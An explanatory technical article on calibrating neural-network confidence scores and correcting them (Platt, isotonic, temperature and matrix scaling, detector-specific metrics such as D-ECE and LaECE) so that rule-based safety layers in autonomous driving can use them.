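# Calibrated classifier confidence as input to rule-based reasoning in safety-critical perception

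## How classifier scores reach a rule layer

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into labels for what is in the scene, usually with a score such as 0.94 for "pedestrian". In a rule-based system, engineers write explicit rules that use these labels to determine what the car, robot or aircraft does next. A rule such as "brake for a pedestrian in the path" is easy to state and check, but the score is harder to interpret. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee that 94% of the images scoring 0.94 contain a pedestrian, even though the score looks like a probability. This agreement between score and frequency is called calibration, and a rule that treats scores as probabilities depends on it.

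### From image to action

The network transforms an array of pixel values into one real number per class, called a logit, which has no fixed scale and may be negative. A function, usually softmax or sigmoid, then maps the logits to numbers between 0 and 1. A number for a property used in the rules, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", is called a concept score. The rule layer combines the concept scores to produce a conclusion or an action.

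In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet classify this arrangement as extraction, in which a learned component outputs symbols with a defined meaning and a symbolic procedure takes them as input. They use the term inference-time enforcement when the rules also restrict what the system may do while it runs.

Driving research has examples of both. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) feeds one dashcam image to two networks. An object detector scores "red light" and "car in front", and an action selector scores "accelerate" and "brake". From these scores, the rule layer computes the probability that the requirement to brake for a red light or a car in front is satisfied. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva et al., 2026) applies rules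 to the driving commands themselves. A driving network proposes a command, five rules turn the detected scene into limits on throttle, brake and steering, and the guard replaces any command outside those limits with the nearest one inside them.

### Why softmax outputs sum to one

For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, softmax gives class $k$ the score

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

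The exponential in the softmax makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one. This holds even for a network with random weights.

If the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background, the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling every logit raises the pedestrian score to 0.997 but doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the classifier makes the same decisions with the same accuracy. The share of the images that show a pedestrian also stays the same, so at most one of 0.936 and 0.997 can match it.

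Adding the same constant to every logit, by contrast, does not change the scores, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give 0.936 again. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so its output does not show how strongly the image supports any class. Even when an object belongs to none of the listed classes, their scores still sum to 1.0.

Training pulls the scores towards frequencies, up to a point. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score given to the true class. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that this penalty, averaged over a whole population, is lowest when the scores equal the true class probabilities. A training set, however, typically has only one label per image, and a network flexible enough to fit every label can lower its penalty further by driving the scores towards 1. *Uncertainty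 in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists this among the main sources of miscalibration. Overconfidence is common but not universal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that some recent architectures, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

Softmax also assumes that exactly one class is correct. A pedestrian and a red light can appear together, so a model that detects several concepts normally applies a separate sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit, and the results need not sum to one. Manginas and colleagues use sigmoid for the objects and softmax for the choice between accelerating and braking.

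### Calibration, accuracy and usefulness

Let $Y$ be the true class of a randomly drawn image and $p_k$ the score that the classifier gives to class $k$. The classifier is calibrated for class $k$ if, for every score $p$ that it outputs,

$$P(Y = k \mid p_k = p) = p$$

When a pedestrian score is calibrated, 80% of the images that score 0.8 contain a pedestrian. Silva Filho and colleagues call this classwise calibration when it holds for every class. They distinguish it from confidence calibration, which checks only the highest score for each image, and from multiclass calibration, which requires the whole vector of scores to be right at once. Much of the literature reports confidence calibration, which is usually not enough for a rule layer because a pedestrian rule uses the pedestrian score even when the cyclist score is higher. Lane argues that multiclass calibration may matter in safety-critical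 work, where the right action can depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave it a probability between 40 and 49%. Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, so a single forecast, or a classifier's score for a single camera frame, is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated on its own.

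Calibration is different from accuracy. Lane notes that if a classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7 and seven are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten even though three are wrong. A detector can also be accurate but badly calibrated. If it scores 0.7 on every frame with a pedestrian and 0.3 on every frame without one, it makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5, but it is badly calibrated because all the frames it scores at 0.7 contain a pedestrian.

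Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames show a pedestrian, and a detector outputs 0.1 for every frame. The detector is calibrated, because 10% of the frames scoring 0.1 show a pedestrian. But a rule that brakes above 0.5 will never brake, and lowering the threshold to 0.05 will make it brake on every frame. Valdenegro-Toro describes constant confidence of this sort as a way to cheat calibration. A second detector gives 0.8 to 100 frames, 80 of which show a pedestrian, and 0.022 to the other 900, 20 of which do. It is also calibrated (20 out of 900 is 2.2%), but with its scores, the rule with the 0.5 threshold brakes on 80 of the 100 frames that show a pedestrian and on 20 that don't.

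*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a calibrated classifier can be far from the true probability on individual inputs, because the definition of calibration averages over all inputs with the same score. For example, if half of the frames scoring 0.9 come from daylight, where 99% contain a pedestrian, and half from night, where 81% do, the average is 90% and the detector counts as calibrated at that score. But at night, a rule that uses the score receives a value nine points too high.

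### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A score below 1 can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the observation. For example, a distant upright shape in heavy rain covers only a few pixels and could equally be a person or a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, as when the image clearly shows a person in a carnival costume but the training data contained nothing similar. As a rule of thumb, more training data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

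Silva Filho and colleagues quantify the distinction in a toy problem with ten cases and three classes. The Brier score, a squared distance between scores and true labels, averages 0.71. The best possible model for those inputs would still average 0.45, which is the aleatoric part, and the other 0.26 is epistemic. Perfect recalibration of the existing scores removes 0.19 of the epistemic part but cannot remove the last 0.07, because the model gives identical scores to cases that a better model could distinguish.

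The rule of thumb has limits in both directions. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that extra measurements can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, a radar return may resolve an ambiguity that a rainy camera image could not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much more data comes from the same source. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the label in another region equals a hidden bit. A single example from the second region reveals the bit, but no number of examples from the first does. A fleet that records only motorways has roughly the same problem with school crossings.

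The cause cannot be identified from a single score. The score can stay high even when the input is unfamiliar. Lane cites work that attributes overconfident predictions far from the training data to the piecewise linear functions inside most modern networks.

### What the network can pass to a braking rule

Suppose a rule triggers braking if there is a pedestrian and the pedestrian is in the path, and the network scores each of these two concepts at 0.9. The scores add up to 1.8, so they cannot come from a single softmax, whose outputs sum to 1. "In the path" should be a separate condition. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues count an obstacle as a threat only if it lies within a corridor around the car's planned route, because a fixed box ahead of the bumper triggers needless braking for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends.

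The rule as written contains "and" but no arithmetic, so how it can use two values of 0.9 depends on how they are passed to it. There are four main options.

- A hard label, "pedestrian: yes; in path: yes", keeps the most likely answer in a form that ordinary logic can use, and loses how close the call was, so that 0.51 and 0.99 look alike.
- One probability per concept, 0.9 and 0.9, keeps the strength of the evidence, and loses whether the missing 0.1 reflects a murky image or an ignorant model.
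- A distribution or an interval over each probability, say 0.6 to 0.97, keeps how firmly the evidence supports the figure of 0.9, and loses the single number that a simple threshold needs.
- A set of possible labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", can keep a chosen probability of containing the true label, and loses any ranking of the labels inside it.

Real systems mix these forms. The red-light rule in the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses a graded score. It weights its speed limit by the confidence in the light, so a doubtful red light slows the car instead of stopping it abruptly. Manginas and colleagues use ranges, such as a red-light probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Their ranges describe how far a score can move when the pixels change slightly, rather than the model's ignorance, but the rule layer has to reason with an interval in either case.

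An interval is worth passing to a rule only if the rule specifies what to do when the interval straddles the threshold. A probability is more useful than a label only if it is at least roughly calibrated, because multiplying or comparing miscalibrated scores gives results that look precise but don't reflect the actual probabilities.

### Why engineers keep the rules, and what rules cannot repair

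A network could learn to map images straight to braking, and many driving systems do something close to that. One reason to keep explicit rules behind a learned recogniser is that traffic law already consists of rules, such as stopping at red and yielding to a pedestrian on the crossing. When a network learns such a rule from examples, it is unclear whether it has learned the rule itself or only a pattern that usually coincides with it. An engineer or inspector can read a written rule, compare it with the law and change it without retraining anything. Written rules also make decisions traceable after an incident. In the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the same scene always yields the same correction, and each correction can be traced to the rule that caused it.

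Some evidence suggests that the rules improve driving as well as help explain it. On simulated routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the driving network completed 70.7% of routes cleanly without the guard and 81.3% with it, and the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. This comparison is a little weak because the unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard, not from a new run alongside the guarded one. The guard also made the car slower and, on familiar routes, slightly reduced performance.

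All of this is, in the paper's words, "conditional on perception reporting the hazard correctly". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, gives the example of a network that classifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The car then follows a correct rule for speed limits and drives through the junction at a legal speed without stopping.

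The experiment by Manginas and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the input, even when the networks are accurate. Their two networks reached accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%, and the rule stayed the same throughout. With a pixel perturbation of 0.00001, the verifier could certify that the system would keep satisfying the rule for 96.82% of test images. With a perturbation of 0.0005, this fell to 6.21%. The verifier uses conservative bounds, so failing to certify an image does not prove that the system would break the rule. However, the rule layer was small, and almost all of the looseness in the bounds came from the networks.

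Rules can expose some errors. If the detector reports a red light and the action selector reports "accelerate", a rule can flag the conflict, but it takes more information to determine which output is wrong. In one test scene, the driving network classified a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it. The guard stopped the car because radar, which needs no class label, detected a solid object. Without the radar return, the same collision rule would not have triggered.

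## Measuring and correcting classifier confidence

A rule layer cannot fix a misleading confidence score, so engineers compare the scores with how often the classifier is right and correct them before connecting the rules. Both steps need labelled images that were not used in training, because a network is usually more accurate and more confident on its training images.

### Measuring miscalibration

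Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it for $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

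Maximum calibration error (MCE) keeps only the worst bin:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
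| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.072 |

The ECE is 0.005 + 0.015 + 0.072 = 0.092, and the MCE is 0.12. Both are unsigned, so they don't distinguish the underconfidence in the lowest bin from the overconfidence in the other two. The direction matters for a braking rule because a pedestrian score that is too high causes needless braking, while one that is too low can prevent braking. The location of the gap also matters, since a rule with a threshold of 0.5 depends mostly on the scores near 0.5.

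The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all 1,000 predictions in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.742, the accuracy is 0.66 and the ECE drops to 0.082, because the underconfident predictions offset some of the overconfident ones. Merging bins can never raise the ECE. Very narrow bins can inflate it. If every prediction had a bin to itself, the accuracy in each bin would be 0 or 1, and a perfectly calibrated classifier that always output 0.8 would get an ECE of 0.32. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its bin count and sample size.

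The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Let $p_{ik}$ be the score of image $i$ for class $k$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2 \qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}\log p_{ik}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an object scores of 0.936 for pedestrian, 0.047 for cyclist and 0.017 for background. If the object is a pedestrian, the Brier score is 0.007 and the log loss is 0.07. If it is a cyclist, the Brier score is 1.79 and the log loss is 3.07. The Brier score never exceeds 2, but the log loss is infinite if the true class has a score of 0.

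Both measures reward useful scores as well as calibrated ones. Both calibrated detectors in the previous section have an ECE of about zero, but the average squared error of the pedestrian score is 0.090 for the detector that gave every frame 0.1 and 0.036 for the other. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) rank correction methods by how much they improve the Brier score. They argue that a correction applied to finished scores cannot add information about the image, so any improvement must come from better calibration. A method that lowers the ECE by removing useful distinctions between scores is penalized.

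### Calibration for the cases a rule uses

The ECE formula above uses only the highest score for each image, so this top-label ECE can be zero even when the score that a rule uses is miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier gives 100 images the scores "pedestrian 0.6, cyclist 0.4", and 80 of them show a pedestrian. It gives another 100 images the scores "cyclist 0.6, pedestrian 0.4", and 40 of them show a cyclist and 60 a pedestrian. The top label is correct on 120 of the 200 images, or 60%, so the top-label ECE is zero. But the pedestrian score is 20 points too low in both groups. Per-class ECE detects this error because it bins the pedestrian scores of all images and compares them with the share of images that show a pedestrian.

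*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) finds the same pattern in real detectors. In every one it tests, the highest probability is fairly well calibrated but the others are not. Some corrections adjust only the highest score. In *When to Act* (2026), a study of robots that predict what a person is about to do, isotonic regression (explained below) was applied this way and reached the lowest ECE, 0.039. A rule that uses the probability of the second most likely action would gain nothing from that correction.

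Per-class calibration still averages over day and night, but a rule may apply only at night. Suppose 1,000 frames have a pedestrian score of 0.1, and 100 of them do show a pedestrian, so the score is calibrated. Pedestrians appear in 63 of the 900 daytime frames (7%) and 37 of the 100 night frames (37%). A rule for unlit roads applies only to the night frames, where the score of 0.1 understates the true frequency by 27 points, so the car may not brake.

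The numbers are invented, but such a gap could realistically appear at night. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found significantly higher miss rates at night than by day. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes performed up to 62.9% worse at night. Neither result measures whether pedestrian scores are calibrated at night, but a detector that loses this much evidence is unlikely to keep the same relation between its scores and how often it is right.

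A simple check is to compute the ECE separately for each group and report the largest value. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls this MaxECE. For the frames in the example, MaxECE is 0.27, while the overall ECE is zero.

The corresponding requirement is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced to stop lenders and other institutions from using predictions that are accurate overall but unfair to some groups. For a chosen family of groups $\mathcal{C}$, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$, it roughly requires that

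$$\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid x \in S,\ p(x)=v) - v\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v$$

The algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the gap exceeds $\alpha$, moves those scores to the observed frequency, and repeats until no such gap remains. In the example, it would raise 0.1 to 0.37 at night and lower it to 0.07 by day. It has to repeat because correcting scores for "night" can change the gap for "wet road". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends and that the corrected predictor is no less accurate than the original, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

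For a rule layer, the natural groups are the conditions of the rules, such as night, wet road, or an object near the kerb. The system must be able to tell from its input which group a frame belongs to, which rules out a group such as "frames that really contain a pedestrian". On those frames, a calibrated score will on average be too low, because it also reflects similar frames without a pedestrian.

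The second restriction is the amount of data. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and with ten score bins that is 320 cells to fill. If a cell holds 20 night frames with a true frequency of 0.37, the observed frequency can easily be 0.25 or 0.50. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) finds that group metrics detect miscalibration that whole-population metrics miss, but that the group metrics' values are mostly noise unless they are adjusted for sample noise.

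The case for a special algorithm is less clear. *Measuring multi-calibration* finds ordinary isotonic regression to be a strong baseline. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some tasks, ordinary calibration gave better results within groups than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step. However, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report that their method runs in hundreds of production models at Meta and often improves other metrics too. The method doesn't need a list of protected groups, which partly answers the objection in *Clustered Calibration* (2025) that multicalibration may overlook groups nobody thought to specify. None of this evidence comes from driving. A perception team could sensibly start by measuring the error within each rule's conditions, then add a group-specific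 correction only where that error is large and the data can support it.

### Correcting scores after training

Post-hoc calibration leaves the network unchanged and learns a function that converts its scores into better-calibrated ones. The held-out images used to fit this function should come from the conditions in which the system will run, and testing the result requires a separate set of images.

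Platt scaling is a method for yes-or-no questions such as "is this a pedestrian?". It takes the logit $z$ and outputs

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Platt scaling fits $a$ and $b$ by minimising log loss on the held-out data. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a score of 0.94 becomes 0.76. As long as $a$ is positive, the images keep their order from least to most likely to show a pedestrian. Fitting two parameters takes little data, but they can produce only one family of S-shaped curves. If the real distortion has another shape, Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs such a case.

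Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. For example, four held-out images have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the second and fourth show a pedestrian. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any monotonic distortion but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. The example shows both of its typical faults, since the method no longer distinguishes 0.4 from 0.6 and assigns certainty at each end based on one image. A probability of exactly 1 is dangerous as input to a rule, and with real data the outermost steps may also rest on a handful of images.

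Temperature scaling works on all classes at once. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the effect is as follows.

| Temperature | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |

Suppose 100 held-out images all have these logits, and 74 show a pedestrian, 16 a cyclist and 10 neither. The average log loss is 0.95 at $T = 1$ and 0.75 at $T = 2$, so $T = 2$ fits better. In practice the images have different logits, and the chosen $T$ minimizes the average loss over all of them. As $T$ grows, every score approaches $1/K$. Setting $T$ below 1 makes the scores more extreme, which corrects an underconfident network.

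Dividing the logits by $T$ does not change the top class, so accuracy stays the same. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can change it when they correct each class separately. Dividing by $T$ preserves the order of the classes within one image, but it can change how images rank by their score for one class, which a pedestrian rule depends on. An image with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a pedestrian score of 0.787, and one with logits 1.2, 0 and −10 has 0.769. At $T = 2$ the scores are 0.576 and 0.644, so the second image now ranks higher. With a braking threshold of 0.6, the car would brake for both images before the correction and only for the second one after it.

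A single temperature also cannot fix errors that differ between classes, as *probly* (2026) notes. If pedestrian scores are overconfident and car scores are underconfident, the pedestrian scores need a higher temperature and the car scores a lower one. A smaller concern is that the fit usually relies on one label per image, even when people disagree about what the image shows. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the temperature fitted to single labels was lower than the one that best matches human disagreement in all nine test configurations. For vision models, though, the resulting calibration gap averaged only 0.003.

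Beta calibration is another method for yes-or-no questions. It has three parameters and works on the score $s$ instead of the logit. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, give a form that reduces, for a single score, to

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = c + a\log s - b\log(1-s)$$

With $a = b$, this is Platt scaling. Different values of $a$ and $b$ let the method treat the two ends of the scale differently. For example, $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ lower a score of 0.94 to 0.79 but leave 0.06 almost unchanged. The method preserves the ranking of the images by score if $a$ and $b$ are positive. Its curve is smooth and has few parameters, so it cannot follow an irregular distortion.

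Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so that the logit $z_k$ becomes $w_k z_k + b_k$. This can correct an overconfident pedestrian score and an underconfident car score at the same time. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones, which can correct systematic errors such as mistaking cyclists for pedestrians. Dirichlet calibration is matrix scaling with a penalty on large parameters. All three minimise log loss on the held-out data, and all three can change the top class, which can raise or lower accuracy. Their main weakness is the number of parameters. For ten classes, vector scaling has 20 and matrix scaling has 110. For 1,000 classes, matrix scaling has about a million, far too many to estimate reliably from a typical calibration set.

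### Comparisons on image classifiers

Modern interest in these methods began with Guo and colleagues. They found that a small network from the 1990s was well calibrated on photographs in 100 classes, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate but badly overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%. Calibration error was larger in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss rose, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse.

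Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling overfitted and raised it to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues concluded that one parameter is usually enough, and temperature scaling became the default method.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. An accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression and a smooth curve-fitting method called spline calibration did better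 still on all six networks. An engineer who assumed that a network like ConvNeXt was overconfident and lowered its scores by hand would make its calibration worse.

Berta and colleagues reach a different ranking. They measure each method by its win rate, the share of competing methods it beats. In 20 multiclass vision experiments, the uncorrected scores had a win rate below 0.2. Structured matrix scaling, a form of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the number of classes and samples, did best, with a win rate of about 0.95. Vector scaling came third. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were hardly better than temperature scaling, so the old warning about overfitting holds for them. The results for structured matrix scaling show that many parameters are not a problem if the penalty suits the task. Step functions such as isotonic regression often lowered the ECE but made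 the Brier score worse.

This last finding seems to contradict Hekler and colleagues, who rank isotonic regression near the top. But Berta and colleagues apply isotonic regression to each class separately and judge it by the Brier score, while Hekler and colleagues use the accuracy-preserving version and judge it mainly by the ECE. *CalArena* also reuses network outputs from Hekler and colleagues, so the two studies overlap.

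A network that scores each concept with its own sigmoid needs a separate binary correction for each concept. In Berta and colleagues' 13 binary vision experiments, Platt scaling on the logits ranked first, with a win rate above 0.8. Across all their binary tasks, most of which use tabular data instead of images, Platt scaling and beta calibration both ranked in the top three. Either is therefore a reasonable first choice for a concept such as "red light". The choice still needs a test on driving data, because neither study includes road scenes and Hekler and colleagues found that the calibration patterns from ImageNet did not carry over to medical images.

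### Object detectors

An image classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box can have the right class but be in the wrong place. Position is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, takes the place of accuracy.

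Küppers and colleagues used this to define the detection expected calibration error:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n} \frac{|I(n)|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,\bigl|\mathrm{prec}(n) - \mathrm{conf}(n)\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all detections and $I(n)$ is the set of detections in bin $n$. The bins can divide the detections by confidence alone, or by confidence together with the position and size of the box.

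For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the D-ECE by confidence alone was 19.2% with an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% with a threshold of 0.75. Only the definition of "correct" differed between the two cases. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed precision in its bin, lowered both figures to 0.9%. A detector's confidence is therefore calibrated only for a particular IoU threshold, and anyone writing a rule that uses it needs to know which one.

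The extra bins again show that calibration error differs between groups of detections. Küppers and colleagues found that it grows towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. For SSD, a faster detector, histogram binning by confidence reduced the D-ECE to 1.3%. But when the bins also separated boxes by width and height, the error was still 10.7%, compared with 11.4% before correction. A version of beta calibration that takes box size as an input reduced it to 4.7%.

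D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the threshold and a perfect box alike. Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct detections:

$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|\mathcal{D}^c_j|}{|\mathcal{D}^c|}\,\Bigl|\overline{p}^{\,c}_j - \mathrm{precision}^c(j)\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)\Bigr|$$

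The index $c$ runs over classes and $j$ over confidence bins, and $\overline{p}^{\,c}_j$ is the mean confidence in a bin. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, then removed the IoU threshold. In their version, LaECE₀, the confidence should equal the IoU, which is zero for a box that matches no object. They illustrate the difference with two detected cars whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the ideal confidences are 1 and 0 under D-ECE, 0.74 and 0 under LaECE, and 0.74 and 0.48 under LaECE₀.

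Kuzucu and colleagues applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset. The values are in percentage points and cover detections with a confidence above 0.3.

| Correction | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
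| Platt scaling, fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Fitting the correction to D-ECE gave a worse LaECE than no correction. A single number cannot express both how likely a detection is to be correct and how well its box fits. This matters for a rule such as "brake if there is a pedestrian and the pedestrian is in the path". If confidence has been matched to IoU, an unmistakable pedestrian with a loose box may score only 0.6, and it would be wrong for the rule to treat that as a 60% chance of a pedestrian. Confidence calibrated for D-ECE is closer to what the first condition needs, and the second condition needs a separate estimate of position.

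On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from a car's camera, isotonic regression reduced the LaECE₀ of the same detector from 20.3 to 9.0, and Platt scaling reduced it to 9.6. Temperature scaling with the same preparation reduced it only to 12.7. For a single yes-or-no score, temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, and the offset $b$ in Platt scaling removes this restriction. Across 14 detectors on COCO, isotonic regression lowered the range of LaECE₀ from 10.6–34.4 to 6.7–8.9. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also reports a large reduction in ECE for every detector and dataset it tested, and isotonic regression again did better than Platt scaling.

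The effect of isotonic regression depended heavily on the source of the held-out images used to fit it. When Kuzucu and colleagues used images from another dataset, the D-ECE on COCO rose from 12.8 to 14.2. With held-out COCO images, the D-ECE fell to 1.3.

### Changing the training instead

Training-time methods are meant to produce calibrated scores from the start, usually by changing the loss. Label smoothing takes a small part of the true class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all classes. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, so the loss is lowest when the true class scores 0.933 rather than 1. Focal loss multiplies the usual penalty by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the score of the true class. With $\gamma = 2$ and a score of 0.9, the factor is 0.01, so images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence have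 almost no further influence on training.

Label smoothing and focal loss both counteract overconfidence, but neither loss is generally lowest when the score equals the true frequency. Suppose 90% of a large group of indistinguishable images show a pedestrian. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.90. With two classes, label smoothing of 0.1 moves the minimum to 0.86, and focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ moves it to about 0.69. These methods produce calibrated scores only if the network's overconfidence happens to cancel this shift, and they worsen the calibration of a network that is already underconfident.

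Kuzucu and colleagues found that post-hoc correction calibrates detectors better than training-time methods do. They tested five training-time methods on COCO. Margin-based label smoothing, a variant that penalises only large differences between logits, raised the D-ECE from 12.8 to 15.6. Cal-DETR, the best of the five, lowered it to 8.7, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.9. Some earlier successes of training-time methods may also be due to weak baselines. On Cityscapes, the ordinary detector had a D-ECE of 13.8 and Cal-DETR had 8.4, but when Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer and on larger images, the ordinary detector reached 2.9 and Cal-DETR 4.0. They did not test focal loss as a calibration method, nor did they test ensembles or evidential networks, which estimate the uncertainty of the probability itself.

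*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) concludes that training-time calibration is worthwhile only for properties that post-hoc rescaling cannot recover. Its example is the detection of tiny people in infrared drone images, where IoU is a poor test of correctness. If an 80 by 80 pixel box is off by two pixels in both directions, the IoU is 0.91. For an 8 by 8 pixel box, the same error gives an IoU of 0.39, and the detection counts as wrong. Training on such labels trains the network to treat many good detections as failures. The paper contrasts drones with vehicle cameras, where IoU is more stable, though a distant pedestrian can also be only a few pixels wide.

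### Objects the detector misses

All these measures and corrections apply only to the boxes that the detector returns. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score to correct. For this reason, Küppers and colleagues calibrate against precision, the share of detections that are correct, rather than recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors in their study. After calibration, 89.9% of its detections were correct, but it still missed 22.7% of the objects.

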